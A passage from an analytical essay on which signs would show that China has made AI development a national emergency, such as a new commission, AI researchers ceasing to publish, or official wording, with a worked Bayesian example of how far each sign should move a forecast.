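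A new body would be a meaningful sign that Beijing was treating AI as an emergency if it could overrule ministries and assign chips and people, but not if it only met to coordinate policy. Zhou Enlai's commission had similar powers in the 1960s. Beijing could also give these powers to the existing Central Science and Technology Commission without announcing it, so the absence of a new body would be only weak evidence that its priorities had not changed.

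Secrecy is easy to impose, and Beijing has restricted some AI researchers' travel since early 2025, so outsiders would learn little from another travel ban. They might learn more if researchers suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If dozens of China's best AI researchers stopped publishing and left their companies within a few weeks, foreign colleagues could draw a similar conclusion, though they would first have to rule out that a new start-up had hired the whole group.

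Official wording is the weakest of these signals. Qian warns against measuring China's determination by mentions of AGI or self-improvement in official documents. Urgent language is already common, as the "extraordinary measures" in the current Five-Year Plan show. Warlike language could also mislead outsiders as much as friendly language. Jordan, a ChinaTalk writer, recalls that Xi promised openness at the World Economic Forum in 2017 and then used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia.

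### How far one sign should change a forecast

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing has decided to put speed first, then sees a report of an order to pool computing power. Such a report would appear 60% of the time if Beijing had made that decision and 10% of the time if it had not. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has enough cases to measure them.

In 100 hypothetical situations like this one, Beijing has changed its priorities in 20, and the report appears in 12 of those. The report also appears in eight of the 80 situations where Beijing has not changed them. Beijing has therefore changed its priorities in 12 of the 20 situations where the report appears, so the analyst should now put the chance of a change at 60%.

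New Politburo wording should change the analyst's estimate much less. Suppose it appears 50% of the time if priorities have changed and 35% of the time if they have not. It would then appear in ten of the 20 situations with a change and 28 of the 80 without one. Ten out of 38 is about 26%, only slightly above the initial 20%, because the wording would often appear even without a change in priorities.

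The starting estimate matters too. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 24% after the report of pooled computing power, so they could reasonably still disagree with the first analyst.

If the first analyst looked carefully for an order to pool computing power and found none, the estimate should fall from 20% to 10%. In the imagined 100 situations, the analyst finds no such order in eight of the 20 with a change and 72 of the 80 without one, so a change has occurred in eight of those 80 cases. This assumes that the analyst would have had a 60% chance of finding an order if there had been a change. For a small secret programme the chance would be much lower, so finding nothing should reduce the estimate by less.

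Three independent signs, each as weak as the Politburo wording, would together raise the estimate from 20% to about 42%. But a Politburo phrase, an editorial that repeats it and a provincial plan that quotes the editorial count as one sign, so the estimate should stay near 26%. A report from a Malaysian data centre that its Chinese customers had all given up their chips to the same lab would be stronger evidence than another dozen editorials.
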